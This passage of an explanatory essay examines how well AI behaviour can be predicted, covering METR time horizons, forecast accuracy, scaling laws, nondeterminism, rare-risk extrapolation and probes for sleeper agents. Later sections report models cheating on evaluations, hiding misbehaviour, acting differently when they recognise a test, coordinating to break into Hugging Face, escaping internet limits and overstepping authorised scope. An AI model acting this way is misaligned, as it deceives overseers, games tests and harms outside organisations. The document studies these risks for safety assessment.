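Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't require a prediction of every action. Their "prediction problem" is to predict whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, which anyone who wants to certify the system as safe has to do. They suspect that the problem has no solution for systems more intelligent than their makers. They don't rely mainly on the halting theorem, since they point out that the same reasoning would count against reliable calculators. Instead they argue as follows:

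1. No intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
2. An algorithm that predicts whether a system is safe has to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the algorithm to itself.
3. The system would then be certain of what it will decide about harmful actions before weighing the reasons.
4. So no such algorithm exists.

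They admit that they find step 1 intuitive but have no proof of it. They accept that an outside observer with a detailed enough model of someone's brain could in principle predict that person's decisions, although the calculation might take far more work than the decision itself. People can also often say what they will probably do, such as not have ice cream for dinner.

Step 1 is plausible if it means that a system can't know exactly what it will decide, but step 3 doesn't require that much knowledge. A chess engine that could follow its programmers' proof would know before searching that it would choose a legal move, but it would still have to search to find out which one. Similarly, a system could have a proof that it will never choose a certain harmful action without knowing what it will choose instead.

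Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that probabilistic forecasts will be enough. They cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970, and interpret it to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A program that controlled an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI and might be just as dangerous. But the theorem is about regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, and a less successful regulator can be good enough, as when a thermostat keeps a room close to 20°C without a model of the weather.

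Their argument is stronger when they ask for a reliable margin of error. If a mistake could cause a catastrophe, showing that a system is probably safe isn't enough unless we also know how far off that probability might be. They know of no method that can prove such a margin for the kinds of system likely to become generally intelligent.

### Limits on the agent and checks on its proposals

A Predictor can also rule out some actions without knowing the Target's goal. For example, even the strongest chess engine can't move a bishop from a white square to a black one. In one of the replies that Yampolskiy reports, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics exclude some futures even for a dominant AI. Such limits are reliable if the theory behind them is right, but they leave a great deal open, just as the bishop can still reach half the squares on the board.

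In another of the replies, the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further, suggesting that a superintelligence's makers could influence its values and that these values would largely determine what the world will look like. This would make the outcome predictable, but only if the system acquires the intended values, and the example of the red square gives reason to doubt that it would.

The Target's design can provide evidence about its goals. Arbital points out that Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win because they knew how it searched for moves. An agent that builds a more capable successor would have to rely on similar reasoning, since it couldn't foresee the successor's exact actions. The theory of how to do this is still limited. *Embedded Agency* reports that an agent becomes inconsistent if it bases trust in its future self on trust in its own reasoning. An agent that trusts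 its future self without a reason may put off a task forever, because it can always do the task later. The positive results cover only restricted kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result rather than the best one.

A weaker Predictor may not need to foresee an action if the Target has to propose it first. As with proofs, checking a proposal can be much easier than finding it. A beginner who would never have found a forced checkmate in three moves can confirm it by going through the opponent's possible replies.

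Other proposals are hard to check as well as to find. A chess move may have no visible purpose until twenty moves later. An example on Arbital is showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century who want to cool their house. They might understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but without an explanation they wouldn't know the facts that make the air conditioner work. They could build it and see what happened, but a trial doesn't help when failure would be irreversible. A Predictor that rejects everything it can't check will avoid many bad proposals, but it will also reject good ones like the air conditioner.

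## How well is the behaviour of AI systems forecast in practice?

A forecast about an AI system may concern what the system can do or what it will do. For example, a chess engine can give away its queen whenever the rules allow it, but it rarely will. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. A company may correctly expect its next model to be able to break into computer networks, but fail to foresee that it will do so without being asked.

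Forecasts of capability are easier to check than forecasts of behaviour, because people publish them as numbers with dates. Many capability forecasts have been roughly right, and those that missed were more often too low than too high. Forecasts of behaviour have a much shorter record.

### Extrapolating a trend

A widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the agent's chance of success for each task length, measured by the time a professional takes. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

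Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person four hours. If its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, it will succeed at 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

To forecast future models, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. If the horizon is *h* today and doubles every *d* days, it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. Small changes in *d* therefore have a large effect on long-range forecasts. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. Over two years, the first figure implies growth by a factor of about 100 and the second by a factor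 of about 290.

The method also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth up to 30 minutes is weak evidence about growth on longer tasks.

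### How accurate have capability forecasts been?

At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, answered a survey about where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
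| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is impressive, since the best score was only 2% when the survey opened, and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The worst miss was on revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

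Forecasters surveyed later did worse. In late 2025 a panel of experts predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a comment below the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems (20%) between them. A rise from 20% for the earlier models combined to 33% for one model is much less dramatic than five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

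The same panel forecast time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure close to that forecast, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

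Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year means a doubling about every seven months. If the experts had extended METR's 89-day trend, they would have forecast about 11 hours. They may have had good reasons for caution, such as Fithian's. They also lacked information. METR sometimes publishes a measurement long after it starts work on a model, so the best published figure can lag behind the best model.

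People closer to the data have also underestimated AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher writes that their 14 January 2026 forecasts about software engineering seemed "much too conservative" only a month later.

In November 2026 METR tried to measure whether AI progress was speeding up, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,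 notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Outsiders could hardly have forecast this better, since part of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released. They also can't check the result properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

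As with the forecasts of people, undecidability doesn't explain these errors. In many cases the model did not exist yet, so there was no code for a Predictor to analyse or run.

### When the measurement is uncertain

A forecast can't be more precise than the measurement that settles it. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The result depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

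| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

A forecaster who had predicted 12 hours and one who had predicted 200 could both claim to have been right. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust, so it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

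METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. It warned in May that its set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update that draws on harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks a computer can mark, but that the models did worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful.

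Scores on tidy tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, a difference that a single time horizon would hide.

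Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths calculated from general test scores were 33 and 41 times as long. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the calculated lengths would be three or four times too long. The remaining gap is probably due to unfamiliar conditions, since METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, which real research often lacks.

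### From small models to large ones

Training a large model is expensive, so developers can use scaling laws to forecast what it will be able to do before they train it. These are formulas, fitted to small models, for how performance improves with more data, more computing power or a larger network. They work well for the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

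Forecasts for particular tasks are less reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see a long period of failure and then a sudden rise, although the model's accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

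Giving credit for individual steps makes the curve of performance against model size smoother, but performance on some tasks changes irregularly however it is scored. In one test from the GPT-4 report, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that a simple law fitted task performance closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A later review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), describes one pattern that still holds: models with the same training loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they learned from the same data. Developers therefore can't rely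 on this pattern to compare models trained on different data.

Another approach replaces the simple formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains one to predict how a model's score on a task will develop, using the model's losses on individual words instead of their average. Over 66 tasks, the network did 44% better than the usual logistic formula. So the earlier failures came at least partly from averaging the losses, which discards useful information that a Predictor can keep.

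### What an exact copy allows

A developer can start a thousand identical copies of a model from the same state, give each the same request, and count how many refuse. The developer can then change a single word and repeat the experiment with copies that haven't been given the first version. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who can't be copied and is changed a little by answering the question once.

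Language models usually choose each word at random according to probabilities, so a single run shows only one of many possible answers. Running the model many times on the same prompt gives an estimate of how common each kind of answer is. If 30 of 100 runs end in a refusal, the true refusal rate is probably between about 21% and 40%. Repeated runs also show which tasks have uncertain results. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied only on the rest. Knowing the task is therefore enough to predict the result for about two-thirds of these tasks.

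A copy of a model is often not perfectly predictable, even when it always chooses the most probable word instead of choosing at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 words or parts of words, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

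Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 101. A model's calculation contains billions of such sums. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. This almost never affects which word the model chooses, but it can when two words are nearly tied, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

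The effect can be large for long chains of reasoning. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the hardware and how many requests the computer handled at once.

The other users' requests are an input that the Predictor doesn't see, so the variation doesn't make the model random in any deep sense. When He's team rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on those requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26. This slowdown is the remaining obstacle, as most providers prefer speed.

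### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would misbehave in about 3,000 of every million requests. A developer would need about three million runs without misbehaviour to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

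In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues propose a way to calculate the probability that a language model will give a particular harmful answer without ever seeing it do so. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a Predictor that can read these probabilities can multiply the ones for the words in the answer. Most requests make the answer extremely unlikely. The danger comes from the few requests that make it likely, which the test may not include.

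Suppose a developer calculates this probability for 1,000 test requests and finds the first three rows of this invented table:

| Most dangerous share of requests | Probability of the harmful answer is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^−16 | measured |
| 1 in 100 | 10^−8 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2, or 1% | extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1, or 10% | extrapolated |

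Each time the requests become ten times rarer, the exponent halves, and the developer extends this pattern to still rarer requests. Formally, a request whose answer has probability *p* gets the score −log(−log *p*), and the share of requests above a given score falls by a constant factor for each extra point. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, gives reasons to expect this pattern among the highest scores from many distributions.

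The developer can now estimate what will happen after release. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains, if a share *q* of requests is above some danger threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* independent requests is above it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In the last row of the table, *q* is 1 in 100,000. The chance of meeting at least one request that produces the harmful answer one time in ten is 1% in a test of 1,000 requests, 63% among 100,000 and almost 100% among a million. The developer should therefore expect a clean test, even though users will almost certainly send such a request.

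When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from the worst request, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a risk is negligible, but too rough for choosing between two similar models. Accuracy also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, a common alternative, it moderately underestimated the extreme values and drastically underestimated the number of dangerous requests.

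The extrapolation assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. It no longer applies if people start using the model for a new kind of work, or if someone deliberately searches for dangerous requests.

### Asking the model and reading its activations

People can often say how they would act in an imaginary situation, and models may be able to do the same. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then gave the actual request to a fresh copy of the model and compared its answer with the prediction. After training for this task, Llama 3 70B predicted these properties of its own answers correctly about 49% of the time. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model trained on records of Llama's answers, predicted them correctly only about 32%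 of the time.

Binder's team concluded that models have some access to facts about themselves that the records don't contain. But the method failed on more complicated behaviour and on questions unlike those in training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025), compared models' statements about sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Developers can hardly rely on self-prediction yet, and a deceptive model could give false answers.

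Instead of questioning the model, a Predictor can also read its activations, the numbers that its neurons pass to one another. A probe is a simple formula, often just a weighted sum of these numbers, that estimates what the model is about to do. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested probes on models that researchers had trained to behave well until a particular signal appeared in the request. The probes read the activations before the model wrote anything. When a case in which the model was about to misbehave was paired with one in which it wasn't, the probes gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time.

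The probe was far more accurate than the models' predictions about themselves, but the researchers had planted the bad behaviour and warned that this might have made it unusually easy to detect. Rare behaviour is hard to pick out even with a good probe. Suppose a probe detects 99% of bad cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones, and the model misbehaves once in 100,000 requests. In a million requests, the probe will catch nearly all of the ten bad cases but also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

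### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave after release only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 requests and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model rated an item from a test as more test-like than one from real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

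Recognising a test changes how models behave. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered its reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it believed it wasn't. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and the tests can't measure how much.

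Even a million test runs give a precise estimate only of how a model behaves when a situation looks like a test, and it may behave differently otherwise. The program that alternates for a thousand outputs and then repeats Left forever poses the same problem, except that the model may change its behaviour because it is being observed. Replaying genuine past requests to a new model makes tests more realistic. But this works poorly for an agent that spends hours on a task, because the record doesn't show how its surroundings would have responded to different actions.

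METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test it was in. The model also cheated and tried to hide misbehaviour, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected both and reported them to METR. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a few weeks after that report, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

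METR's June report had already described cheating in tests and attempts to get around restrictions, so this general kind of behaviour was no surprise. But OpenAI did not anticipate its scale, or that the agents would cooperate and reach a real company. Testing one agent at a time gives little information about what a thousand will do together. OpenAI also lacked information about its own agents during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July.

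At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The company had set up the tests incorrectly. The people running them misjudged the test environment as much as the models. Like the engineers of Ariane 5, they relied on a false assumption about the conditions.

In September an agent that OpenAI was training got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

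Undecidability doesn't explain these events either, since simulating the agents and their surroundings faithfully would probably have revealed the danger. Nobody had such a simulation, partly because a realistic imitation of the internet for a thousand agents would be very expensive. But the main causes were that earlier tests had not covered the conditions the agents faced and that nobody was watching their activity closely enough.

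OpenAI did anticipate a problem with its next model. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An unacceptable rate of overstepping was reason enough to stop, so the tests did not have to predict any particular action to be useful. Nobody can tell how accurate the forecast was, because shelving the release prevented the public use that would have tested it.
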